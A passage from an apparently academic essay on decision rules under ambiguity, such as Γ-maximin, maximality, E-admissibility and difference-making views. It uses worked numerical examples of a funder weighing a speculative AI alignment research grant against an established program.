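Mogensen objects that Γ-maximin makes people act as if the worst estimate for every option were correct. He thinks rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it. In the running example, the funder behaves like someone who is certain the agenda has a 0.1 percent chance of success. She protects herself against losing 0.9 units in expectation by giving up a possible gain of 9.

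The pessimism is even harder to accept when she compares two agendas that would be equally valuable if they succeeded. One has a known 0.2 percent chance of success, and the other has a chance somewhere between 0.1 and 90 percent. Γ-maximin requires her to fund the first, because its lowest expected value is 0.2 units and the other's is 0.1. Few people would defend that choice solely on the grounds that they dislike unknown odds.

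A defender can reply that the rule's pessimism depends on the set of probabilities it uses. Gilboa and colleagues note that a person could apply the rule to a smaller set than her hard evidence leaves open, and that what counts as hard evidence is itself partly subjective, like the choice of a significance level in a statistical test. If the funder excluded the least plausible estimates and kept 1.5 to 5 percent, the agenda would score 1.5 units and the rule would require the grant. This makes the rule much more reasonable, but the decision then depends on which estimates the funder excludes. A funder who can justify excluding everything below 1 percent doesn't need Γ-maximin, because every rule then favors the agenda.

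A related problem is that the verdict depends entirely on the bottom of the range, which may be the number she knows least about. The 0.1 percent came from an agenda with three hurdles, each with at least a 10 percent chance of being cleared. If she had put that minimum at 21 percent, the bottom of the range would have been 0.93 percent and the rule would still have forbidden the grant. At 22 percent, it would have been 1.06 percent and the rule would have required the grant, yet nobody can estimate the chance of a research breakthrough to within one percentage point.

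The best reply is that she often doesn't need an exact lower bound. Γ-maximin forbids the grant whenever the bottom of the range is below the break-even probability of 1 percent, so if she puts it at 0.1 percent when it should be 0.9 percent, the decision is the same. The exact figure matters only when it is close to 1 percent. But she still has to decide whose estimates to include. Suppose twenty advisers put the chance of success at 5 percent and one puts it at 0.5 percent. Unless she can dismiss that one estimate, the rule forbids the grant, and it would still do so if two hundred advisers had said 5 percent.

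### The critique of ambiguity aversion

Some economists think it is a mistake to build a theory of rational choice around ambiguity aversion. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) start from the idea that a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it once someone has explained its implications. Some people stand by the ambiguity-averse choices Ellsberg described, even after reflection, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such choices look much worse when a person has to make several decisions in a row.

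Their main example uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. You can first pay $3 for an investment that returns $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. You then learn whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you choose between red and black, and win $10 if you are right. By then the investment can no longer pay anything and you can't recover the $3, so it seems your choice should not depend on whether you invested.

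Under Γ-maximin it does, if you settle on the best plan in advance and stick to it. Without the investment, the lowest expected value is $3.33 for planning to choose red and $0 for planning to choose black. With the investment, planning to choose black means you win on black or yellow, which have a known combined probability of two thirds, so that plan is worth $3.67 after the $3 cost. Planning to choose red is worth only $0.33 at worst, because there may be no yellow balls. Red is therefore the better choice if you didn't invest, and black is better if you did.

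You could instead reconsider after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If you then update each probability function separately, the probability of red is at least a third and that of black could be zero, so you choose red whether or not you invested. But if you did invest, you abandon the plan that made the investment attractive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss ways of avoiding such reversals and find that these have drawbacks too, including that you may refuse free information, which matters for pilot studies.

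One defense of the original plan is that a bet on black combined with a bet on yellow has known odds, so if you value known odds, you have a reason to complete the combination. You would make the same choice if the investment were free instead of $3, so this isn't the ordinary sunk-cost fallacy of continuing with something because you have already paid for it. But it still requires you to care about what would have happened if the ball had been yellow, even though you know it isn't.

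Al-Najjar and Weinstein also trace Ellsberg's choices to suspicion of whoever offers the bet. They think this habit is sensible in ordinary life but misapplied in experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. A funder who suspects applicants of showing only their best results has a reason to lower her estimates according to how selective she thinks they have been, but that doesn't justify using the lowest estimate for every applicant.

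A funder who accepts their critique still has to find a suitable prior. In *Rejoinder* (2009), they acknowledge that the standard Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The critique also covers only theories that treat ambiguity aversion as a rational taste. They explicitly set aside minimax regret and theories that allow a person to leave some options unranked.

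### Whether the rule recommends itself

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) test decision rules by using them to choose a decision rule. They imagine someone who must settle in advance what to do in each decision she might face, for example by leaving instructions for a broker. They call a rule self-undermining if it tells her to leave instructions that conflict with the rule itself, and they argue that a self-undermining rule can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

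Γ-maximin fails this test in a case based on Ellsberg's urn. A person thinks it equally likely that she will face either of two decisions, each with two options:

| Decision | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lower expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| 1 | Bet on black, plus £1 | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| 2 | Bet on red or yellow, plus £1 | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
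| 2 | Bet on black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-maximin selects the bet on red in decision 1 and the bet on black or yellow in decision 2. If the ball is red, instructions to make those two choices yield £10 in decision 1 and nothing in decision 2, an average of £5. The average is also £5 if the ball is black or yellow. Instructions to make the opposite choice in both decisions yield an average of £6 whatever the color. Judged in advance by lowest expected value, the opposite instructions are better, so Γ-maximin requires her to leave instructions that violate it.

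This case depends on two carefully chosen decisions, but Pettigrew and colleagues also prove a more general result. If someone has precise probabilities for the decisions she might face, spread widely enough that exact ties have zero probability, Γ-maximin accepts a policy only if the policy almost certainly maximizes expected value under one particular probability function in the credal set. Pettigrew and colleagues reject the defense that the rule covers only individual decisions, not the choice of a policy, because its supporters present it as a general theory and because any choice between policies has the same structure as some ordinary choice between bets.

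Another defense is to accept the conflict. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart argues that philosophers are wrong to reject a theory merely because following it leads to avoidably bad outcomes by the theory's own standards. Even if he is right, a foundation that writes its grant policy in advance would still need to know whether to apply the rule to whole policies or to individual grants.

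For many foundations the two kinds of advice would agree. Suppose that, as in the running example, a higher chance of success always makes funding a proposal more attractive. The lowest expected value of any policy then comes from the bottom of the range, as it does for each grant. Under Γ-maximin, the funder therefore acts as if the chance were 0.1 percent in both cases. A conflict can arise only if different proposals have their worst cases under different probability functions. That could happen if one agenda would succeed only if neural networks have compact explanations, and another only if they don't.

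## Measuring the grant's own effect or the state of the whole world

Γ-maximin compares options by their lowest expected values, but the funder still has to decide what those values measure. She could count only the change her grant makes, so that doing nothing is worth zero, or the total value of the world, including what would exist without her grant. This choice can reverse her decision under Γ-maximin. It makes no difference if she maximizes expected value with a single probability function, because switching from one measure to the other adds the same amount to every option's expected value.

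*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives an example with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You already stand to win $100 if the ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Someone then offers you a free $100 bet on black, which you can place on either urn. On its own, the new bet has an expected value of $50 on the known urn but might be worth nothing on the unknown urn. However, if you place it on the unknown urn, you will receive $100 whichever color is drawn, while if you place it on the known urn, your total expected winnings could be as low as $50. Γ-maximin therefore selects the known urn if you count only what the new bet adds, and the unknown urn if you count everything you stand to win.

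### Research as insurance against a catastrophe

The same reversal can happen with an alignment grant. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 4,000 units of good, and its probability is between 5 and 50 percent if the funder does nothing. The agenda does good only by averting the catastrophe. If one would otherwise happen, the agenda averts it with a probability of 0.1 to 10 percent. The established program adds 1 unit whether or not there is a catastrophe. The extreme combinations are:

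| Chance of catastrophe | Chance the agenda averts it | Total if she does nothing | Total with the program | Total with the agenda | Agenda's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | −200 | −199 | −199.8 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 10% | −200 | −199 | −180 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.1% | −2,000 | −1,999 | −1,998 | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | −2,000 | −1,999 | −1,800 | 200 |

If the funder counts only her own effect, the agenda's expected value is lowest, at 0.05 × 0.001 × 4,000 = 0.2 units, when a catastrophe is unlikely and the research is unlikely to avert it. The program adds 1 unit in every row, so Γ-maximin rules out the grant.

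If she counts total value, both options have their lowest expected value when the chance of a catastrophe is 50 percent, which means an expected loss of 2,000 units. The program adds 1 unit, bringing the total to −1,999. The agenda adds at least 0.5 × 0.001 × 4,000 = 2 units, bringing the total to at least −1,998. Γ-maximin therefore requires the grant, because its worst-case total is higher.

Either way, the funder acts as if the agenda had only a 0.1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe. She acts as if the catastrophe itself had a 5 percent probability when she counts her own effect, because that makes her grant least useful, but a 50 percent probability when she counts total value, because that makes the world worst.

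With these ranges, the two baselines lead to different decisions whenever the loss from a catastrophe would be between 2,000 and 20,000 units. On either baseline, Γ-maximin forbids the grant below 2,000 and requires it above 20,000. Even counting total value may not justify funding an agenda that might be almost hopeless. If the bottom of the agenda's range were 0.04 percent instead of 0.1, it would add only 0.8 units in the worst case, and the funder would have to reject it on the total-value baseline too.

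The baselines give different results because the agenda, like insurance, does the most good when the outlook is worst. In the original running example, success was worth 100 units regardless of how the rest of the world was going, so counting total value would not have justified the grant. It also would not justify research that pays off only if AI development goes well, because the probabilities that make the world look worst also make that research look worst.

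These results assume that the two ranges vary independently, so that the credal set includes every combination of probabilities from them. That assumption may be wrong, because if alignment is very hard, a catastrophe is more likely and any particular agenda is less likely to avert it. Suppose the funder's probabilities are linked in this way, and vary linearly from a 50 percent chance of catastrophe with a 0.1 percent chance of averting it to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with a 10 percent chance of averting it. The agenda then adds at least 2 units under every function in the set, and she should fund it on either baseline. If high probabilities of catastrophe instead went with high probabilities of averting it, the two baselines would still lead to different decisions.

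The total-value verdict also depends heavily on the highest estimate of the risk. If the funder lowered that estimate from 50 to 20 percent, the agenda would add only 0.8 units in the worst case, and Γ-maximin would rule out the grant. One adviser who is unusually worried about AI could therefore determine the decision, just as one who is unusually doubtful about the agenda could when the funder counted only her own effect.

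### Why maximality gives the same answer on both baselines

Let W_p be the expected value of the world under the probability function p if the funder does nothing, and let D_p(a) be the change that option a makes to that value. Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest D_p(a) if she counts only her own effect, and by their lowest W_p + D_p(a) if she counts total value. W_p is the same for every option but varies with p, so including it can change which p gives an option its lowest value.

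Maximality avoids this problem because it compares two options under the same function. The difference between options a and b is (W_p + D_p(a)) − (W_p + D_p(b)), which equals D_p(a) − D_p(b), so whatever would have happened anyway cancels out. In the table, the program is better than the agenda by 0.8 units in the first row and worse in the other three, on either baseline. Maximality therefore permits both choices. For the same reason, the choice of baseline doesn't affect E-admissibility or minimax regret.

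Interval dominance can depend on the baseline, because it compares one option's best case with another's worst. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 30,000 units. The agenda's own effect is then at least 1.5 units, so interval dominance rules out the program. But the agenda's expected total value runs from −14,985 to −1,350, and the program's from −14,999 to −1,499. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the rule permits both choices when applied to total value, even though the agenda is better under every probability function.

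### Buchak's three kinds of program

The philosopher Lara Buchak considers a donor for whom ambiguity counts against insurance. Buchak (2023), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, imagines a world with three possible futures: a bad one worth −100, a neutral one worth 0 and a good one worth 100. The bad and good futures are both unlikely. She compares three programs that each add 1 unit of expected value:

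- A steady-increase program makes the neutral future slightly better. Her examples include bed nets against malaria and cash transfers to people in need.
- Existential insurance lowers the probability of the bad future by 1 percentage point. A campaign to abolish nuclear weapons is an example.
- An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of the good future by 1 percentage point, as a program to colonize Mars might.

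A donor who maximizes expected value is indifferent between the three. A risk-averse donor, who gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, ranks insurance first and the lottery ticket last.

Buchak then makes the effects of insurance and the lottery ticket ambiguous by replacing the exact 1 percentage point with a range centered on it. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5 points, each of these programs adds between 0.5 and 1.5 units. Buchak scores options by the Hurwicz rule. With a weight of 0.25 on the upper end, each scores 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75 units, against 1 for the steady program. Any donor who puts less than half the weight on the upper end prefers the steady program. Such a donor is indifferent between insurance and the lottery ticket, because a unit of expected value counts the same whether it comes from avoiding the bad future or reaching the good one.

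Buchak points out that risk aversion can't produce this ranking. If the three programs are equally good on average, a risk-averse donor prefers insurance to the steady program, and a risk-seeking donor prefers the lottery ticket. Only an ambiguity-averse donor can rank the steady program first, and even she may prefer insurance if she is also risk-averse enough.

Her result differs from the catastrophe example because her donor knows how likely the bad future is without the donation. The expected value of the world without the donation is therefore a single number, and adding it to the value of all three options can't change their order. In the catastrophe example, the probability without the grant could be anything from 5 to 50 percent.

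An unknown background risk doesn't reverse her ranking by itself. Suppose the agenda removed between 0.005 and 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, whatever the initial risk. Its own effect would still range from 0.2 to 200 units. But its worst total would be −1,999.8, below the program's −1,999, so Γ-maximin would forbid the grant on both baselines. The agenda is a hedge against ambiguity only if it removes a proportion of the risk, so that it does more good when the risk is greater.

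Whether alignment research works as existential insurance depends on where the risk comes from. If a catastrophe is likely because nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, a solution could be worth more the greater the danger, but if the cause is developers ignoring safety research, a solution might help least when the danger is greatest. Buchak recognizes that an ambiguity-averse donor may favor a charity that hedges against ambiguity already in the world, although she is discussing how to split donations, not existential insurance.

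There is a lot of ambiguity to hedge against. Greaves and MacAskill cite a literature review and a survey of conference participants with estimates of the risk of human extinction from about 1 to 50 percent. They see no reason to think that work such as pandemic preparedness makes the state of the world more ambiguous. In the catastrophe example, however, the agenda makes it slightly more ambiguous. Total expected value spans 1,800 units with the program, from −1,999 to −199, and 1,818 with the agenda, from −1,998 to −180. Γ-maximin still selects the agenda when the funder counts total value, because the rule depends on the worst case, not the width of the range.

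### Whether caution about one's own effect is benevolent

Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational, but that an altruist who has it anyway should apply it to the state of the world, not to the difference she makes herself. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) give the detailed argument in *On the desire to make a difference*. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. A person with difference-making preferences instead prefers the option with which she makes the bigger difference.

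Greaves and colleagues first set aside a crude version of this preference. Jacinta and Abdullah both see a drowning child. Only one of them can attempt the rescue, and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. To exclude cases like this, the researchers define the difference someone makes as the value of what happens if she acts minus the value of what would have happened if she had done nothing. By that measure, Jacinta does better to let Abdullah go in. Someone who maximizes the expected difference she makes chooses the same actions as someone who maximizes the expected value of the world. The conflict with benevolence arises when she is also averse to risk or ambiguity in the difference she makes.

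Their main case against such risk aversion uses a fair coin. With one set of numbers, the total value of the world is:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Option A adds 10 either way, while B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails. A person who is cautious about her own effect may prefer A. If she values each addition at its square root, for example, A scores about 3.16 on average and B scores 2.5. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

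This is a strong objection to risk aversion about one's own effect, but it doesn't apply to ambiguity aversion. The funder in the running example is neutral about risk. If one option stochastically dominates another under every probability function in her credal set, it has the higher expected value under every function, and subtracting what would have happened anyway doesn't change that ranking. Its lowest and highest expected effects are therefore also higher, so neither Γ-maximin nor the Hurwicz rule can lead her to choose the dominated option. Greaves and colleagues accept that there is no parallel violation.

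Their other objection, which they call collective defeat, does carry over. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls. In a second urn, the share of black balls is between 40 and 60 percent. One ball will come from each urn, and two donors each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second does as much good as saving 10.5.

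The known urn is worth 5 lives in expectation to each donor, and the unknown urn is worth between 4.2 and 6.3. If both donors use Γ-maximin and count only their own effects, both choose the known urn. One of them is certain to win whichever urn they share, but they save 10 lives with the known urn and would have saved 10.5 with the unknown one. They also both choose the known urn under the Hurwicz rule if each puts less than about 0.38 of the weight on the upper end. If they instead cared about ambiguity in the total number of lives saved, they could both settle on the unknown urn, because once one of them has chosen it, the other removes all the ambiguity by choosing it too.

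Greaves and colleagues argue that benevolent preferences could not have this effect. People often coordinate badly because they have false beliefs about each other or disagree about the facts, but Bussaba and Rochana's problem could arise even if they knew everything about each other's plans and agreed on every probability. If two people share both their probabilities and their values and maximize expected value, the best combination of choices is always stable, since neither can improve on it by acting differently. Greaves and colleagues concede that someone could deny any tension between benevolence and collective defeat. But they think benevolence is a virtue because it tends to make things go better, and that this should still hold when several people are benevolent.

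The argument is weaker against a particular grant decision. The two donors end up worse off because the ambiguity in their bets cancels when they act together. In the catastrophe example, no ambiguity cancels if one funder chooses the program. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent and the agenda has a 0.1 percent chance of averting it, the program is better in expectation. The objection shows that habitually judging grants by their own effects can be collectively harmful, but not that this funder made the wrong choice.

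Caring about total value doesn't guarantee good coordination either. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors who both care about the total but accept different levels of risk, and end up with a result that is certainly worse than one they could have reached together. According to the paper, people with the same attitude to risk in the total can avoid this, but Bussaba and Rochana have the same attitude and still lose.

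Donors could instead be cautious about the difference they make as a group. Bussaba and Rochana would then choose the unknown urn. Greaves and colleagues make the same suggestion for risk aversion, but ask why the group should stop at two people. If it includes everyone whose choices affect the outcome, caring about the group's effect comes close to caring about the state of the world. A foundation, though, might have a practical reason to limit the group, for example to a few funders who share information and plan their grants together.

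The paper suggests that people who want to be sure of making a difference may be looking for meaning in their own lives. That is understandable, but Greaves and colleagues doubt that it makes sense for someone who expects to find meaning through benevolence. A more practical defense of measuring the grant's own effect is that a funder can often estimate it much better than the value of the whole world. This is true of the established program, whose effect is 1 unit in every case, but less true of the agenda, because she can't calculate the benefit of averting a catastrophe without estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

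### Difference-making without a fixed default

Measuring a difference also requires a default to measure it from, and it isn't always clear what counts as "doing nothing." A foundation that has to spend its budget might treat its current grants as the default. In the catastrophe example, if it already funds the program, switching to the agenda would change expected value by between −0.8 and 199 units. Because the lower figure is negative, the foundation should keep the program under Γ-maximin. If it already funds the agenda, switching to the program would change expected value by between −199 and 0.8 units, so it should keep the agenda. Two foundations with the same evidence and values should then each keep their current grant, even if one funds the program and the other funds the agenda.

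The essay *Better difference-making views* is sympathetic to caution about one's own effect but rejects the usual version, partly for this reason. It argues that consequentialists have no grounds for treating inaction or the status quo as special, and that a fixed default can lead to paralysis because almost any action might backfire. Suppose the established program has obscure side effects that could add or subtract up to 2 units. Its lowest possible effect is then −1, so Γ-maximin favors doing nothing. Switching to total value doesn't help if the side effects vary independently of everything else.

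One response to paralysis is to leave out some of the obscure effects. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that a person base her decisions on the beneficiaries about whom she is not clueless. One version can lead her to choose an option that is worse than another however things turn out. Another version avoids this, but both can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues think their approach favors causes with near-term benefits, so it might well count against speculative alignment research.

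*Better difference-making views* keeps all the effects and revises the comparison instead. One revision handles the coin example by sorting each option's results from worst to best before subtracting. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 25. A adds 10 and 10, and B adds 10 and 15, so the cautious donor correctly chooses B. According to the essay, sorting gives up part of the appeal of difference-making, because it no longer compares outcomes with and without the donor in the same circumstances. Sorting changes nothing for a funder who is averse only to ambiguity, because the average difference is the same in any order.

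The revisions that matter more for the funder stop treating doing nothing as the privileged default. The essay considers measuring each option's effect against a random choice among the available options. If the funder measures from an even chance of funding the agenda or the program, the agenda's effect ranges from −0.4 to 99.5 units and the program's from −99.5 to 0.4. Γ-maximin then requires the grant, which it forbade when she measured from doing nothing.

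The essay also considers treating each option in turn as the default. If she then scores each option by its worst result, the agenda gets −0.8 and the program gets −199, so she should again fund the agenda. This procedure, applied to ambiguity, is the same as minimax regret.

Someone who wants to be cautious about her own effect can therefore support the speculative grant, provided she is as cautious about passing up the agenda as she is about funding it. The drawback is that her ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. A grant panel using such a rule might change its ranking of two proposals because a third arrived, even if it then rejected the third. *Better difference-making views* accepts such changes when they have an intuitive explanation, though it calls its own explanation for the random default only somewhat convincing.

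## Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance: rules that often permit both choices

Under Γ-maximin, the funder must reject the agenda even though it is the better choice across much of her probability range. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance rule out fewer options. In the running example, all three allow her to fund either the agenda or the established program.

As before, P is her credal set and E_p(a) is the expected value of option a under the function p. The rules are:

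- Maximality permits a if, for every alternative b, there is some p in P for which E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b).
- E-admissibility permits a if there is some p in P for which E_p(a) ≥ E_p(b) for every alternative b.
- Interval dominance permits a if the highest E_p(a) in P is at least as large as the lowest E_p(b) in P, for every alternative b.

Maximality permits an option if its expected value is at least as high as each rival's at some probability in the range, which can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility is stricter because it requires a single probability at which the option does at least as well as every rival.

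The program is better at a probability of 0.1 percent and the agenda is better at 10 percent, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit either choice. As Troffaes points out, these two rules always agree when there are only two options, because each option has only one alternative to match. Interval dominance also permits both choices, because the program's value of 1 unit lies inside the agenda's range of 0.1 to 10.

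Interval dominance is the most permissive of the three because it compares one option's best case with another's worst case, even when the two cannot occur together. Suppose two teams ask for the same amount of money to pursue the same agenda. The funder puts the weaker team's chance of success between 0.1 and 10 percent, and she is sure that the stronger team's chance is twice as high. If success is worth 100 units, the expected value of funding the weaker team is between 0.1 and 10 units, and that of funding the stronger team is between 0.2 and 20. Because these ranges overlap, interval dominance permits her to fund the weaker team. Maximality and E-admissibility both forbid it, because funding the stronger team is worth twice as much whatever the weaker team's chance is.

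Interval dominance is a poor final rule, but Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter. Maximality and E-admissibility also rule out anything it rules out, and it needs less arithmetic. With interval dominance, a panel with 50 proposals would calculate 100 expected values, the lowest and highest for each proposal. Applying maximality from the start would take 2,450 calculations, one for every ordered pair of proposals.

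If the funder narrows her credal set, these three rules may permit fewer options, but they never permit one they previously forbade. If she could exclude every probability below 2 percent, for example, they would no longer permit her to reject the agenda. Γ-maximin lacks this property, and in the same case it switches from forbidding the grant to requiring it.

### Incomparability and indifference

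Being free to choose either option is different from being indifferent between them, because indifference would end as soon as one option improved. If the program's value rose from 1 to 1.1 units, an indifferent funder would have to choose it. Under maximality she could still choose either, because the agenda is worth more than 1.1 units at any probability of success above 1.1 percent. Maximality would require the program only if it were worth more than 10 units.

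Mogensen counts a person as indifferent between two options only if they have equal expected value under every probability function in her set. The agenda and the program have equal expected value only when the agenda's chance of success is 1 percent, so they are incomparable for the funder, meaning that she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Incomparability differs from equality because the agenda is incomparable with both a program worth 1 unit and one worth 1.1. If the agenda were exactly as good as both programs, the programs would be equally good, but the second is better.

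Incomparability can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the funder is about to support the 1.1-unit program but switches to the agenda, and then to the 1-unit program. Maximality permits each switch considered alone, yet she ends up 0.1 units worse off whatever the agenda's chance of success. DiGiovanni (2026) replies in *Cluelessness* that arguments of this kind assume decision-tree separability, which is roughly the principle that what a person should do now doesn't depend on options she has already passed up. He finds this principle far less plausible than the view that options can be incomparable. The funder can also avoid the loss without breaking any rule if she remembers what she gave up, because maximality never requires her to make the second switch.

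### A grant that is never the best choice

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different choices once there is a third option. Suppose the funder can also make a mixed grant, which spends 40 percent of the budget on each project and loses the remaining 20 percent to overhead. If results are proportional to spending, the mixed grant is worth 0.4 + 40p units, where p is the agenda's chance of success with full funding. The last column of the table shows an even split without overhead, which the funder cannot yet choose.

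| Chance of success | Program | Agenda | Mixed grant | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2% | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The program is better than the mixed grant at any probability below 1.5 percent, and the agenda is better than it at any probability above about 0.67 percent. At every probability, then, at least one of the two is better, so E-admissibility rules out the mixed grant. Maximality permits it, because neither the program nor the agenda is better than it across the whole range.

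The funder knows that one of the other options is better than the mixed grant by at least 0.2 units, though she doesn't know which. A supporter of E-admissibility can object that the mixed grant wouldn't be the right choice at any chance of success. She can reply that the supporter can't tell her which option she should have chosen instead. E-admissibility can permit compromises. It would permit this one if the two projects helped each other enough to make the mixed grant worth more than 1 unit at a 1 percent chance of success.

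Now suppose she can divide the budget evenly without overhead. The even split is worth 0.5 + 50p, more than the mixed grant at every probability, so maximality forbids the mixed grant as well. Both rules permit the even split because it ties with the two original options at 1 percent, though it is never better than both.

This illustrates a general result that Troffaes reports. Maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever a person can mix her options in any proportion and her credal set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The result can be proved with a game about an option that is not best under any probability function in the set. One player chooses a mixture of the other options, her opponent chooses a function from the set, and she wins the amount by which her mixture beats the original option. If she chose second, she could always win something, because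 under each function some other option is better. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that she can guarantee the same minimum winnings when she chooses first (the set must also include its endpoints). One mixture therefore beats the original option under every function. Against the mixed grant, the mixture with the largest guarantee spends 60 percent on the program and 40 percent on the agenda. It is worth 0.6 + 40p, which is 0.2 units more than the mixed grant whatever the chance of success.

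The condition about averages can matter to a grant panel. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of success at 0.1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and the panel includes only those two figures in its credal set. At 0.1 percent, the even split is worth 0.55 units and the program 1. At 10 percent, the split is worth 5.5 and the agenda 10. The split is no longer the best choice at any probability in the set, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality still permits it, because no other division of the budget does better on both advisers' figures. E-admissibility therefore lets the panel compromise between the advisers only if its credal set also includes a probability between their figures.

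A funder who can't divide her budget could toss a fair coin to choose between the program and the agenda. Before the toss, this is also worth 0.5 + 50p. If she counts it as an option, maximality rules out the mixed grant even when no even split is available. Elliott Thornley used this kind of reasoning in the essay that won a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's arguments. According to the summary in Aldred and Tremlett (2026), *Results*, Thornley proposes that people with imprecise credences exclude any option they can tell is never best, and choose one that is uniquely best under some function in the set.

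Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but doubted that such people have to prefer randomizing. The coin example shows one reason for doubt. Before the toss, the funder prefers tossing the coin to the mixed grant at every probability. But once the coin has landed on the program, she has no preference between the program and the mixed grant. She therefore has a reason to toss the coin only if she commits in advance to following the result. Clifton also thinks that being the best under one probability function is very weak support for an option, since it may look terrible under the others.

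### A check with six bets

Troffaes's coin, which lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 percent, gives a different verdict for each of the three rules. His six bets are:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Which rules permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
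| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance only |

Like the mixed grant, bet 5 is never the best, but no single bet beats it throughout the range. A lottery with a 20 percent chance of bet 2 and an 80 percent chance of bet 3 does beat it, because that lottery is worth 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Only interval dominance permits bet 6, since bet 1 is slightly better at every probability in the range.

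Γ-maximin selects bet 5, so a cautious funder could choose an option that E-admissibility forbids. Troffaes proves that maximality, by contrast, always permits whatever Γ-maximin selects.

### Choosing between maximality and E-admissibility

Mogensen's main argument for maximality is that it doesn't require a preference where the person has none. Any other rule that compares options two at a time by expected value will sometimes require her to prefer one option even though some probability function in her set doesn't favor it. He compares maximality to supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If "bald" has no exact boundary, it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Similarly, the agenda is better than the program on some ways of making the funder's credence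 precise and worse on others, so she has no settled preference.

This is a good argument against Γ-maximin, but it isn't a reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility, which also leaves the agenda and the program unranked. One of Mogensen's separate objections to E-admissibility is that it conflicts with the preferences Ellsberg described, for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences.

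The conflict is less serious than it sounds. Red is the best bet in the first pair if at most 30 of the 90 balls are black, and "black or yellow" is the best in the second pair if at least 30 are. E-admissibility and maximality therefore both permit these choices when someone makes them separately. E-admissibility can rule them out only if one probability function has to justify both together, and then maximality can too. Suppose the two bets with known odds pay $99 instead of $100. Together they have an expected value of $99, while the other two have a combined expected value of $100 however many balls are black. If the bettor must choose one plan for both bets, maximality forbids her to give up that $1 of expected value for known odds.

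Mogensen's objection about binary independence is stronger. Binary independence requires that a person's preference between two options not depend on what else is available. E-admissibility permits both options when the funder chooses between only the program and the mixed grant, and also when she chooses between only the agenda and the mixed grant. But when all three are available, it forbids the mixed grant, even though neither of the other two is better than it. Maximality forbids an option only when another available option is better than it.

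Even under maximality, adding an option can change which of the existing options are permitted. The funder may choose either the program or the mixed grant when those are the only two. If the even split becomes available, she may still choose the program but not the mixed grant. Mogensen accepts this, and also concedes that maximality can permit an option that isn't best under any probability function and can let someone turn down two successive bets that together guarantee a gain. He concludes only that no alternative rule is better overall, so we can't rule maximality out.

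Mogensen thinks the difference between the rules could matter to donors. Granting a sick child's wish might do more good than distributing malaria nets if saving lives enlarged the population and that turned out to be harmful. But in that case, funding family planning would probably do more good than either. If some other charity does more good than granting wishes in every scenario where wishes do more good than nets, E-admissibility forbids the donor to pay for wishes, while maximality may still permit it. He isn't sure that suitable charities exist. A general-purpose alignment project could be in the same position as wishes if, whichever approach turns out to work, funding a specialist in that approach would have been better.

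De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, identifies the principles that separate the two rules. He considers how a person would choose from every possible finite menu of options. Both rules satisfy a group of conditions he calls Archimedean. For example, adding the same gamble to every option must not change her choice, and she may reject an option only if she is convinced that another is worth paying some positive price to have instead. De Bock then considers two further conditions:

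- Binarity: she accepts an option from a menu exactly when she would accept it against each of the others alone.
- Mixing: if she rejects an option when combinations of its rivals are available, she also rejects it when only the rivals themselves are.

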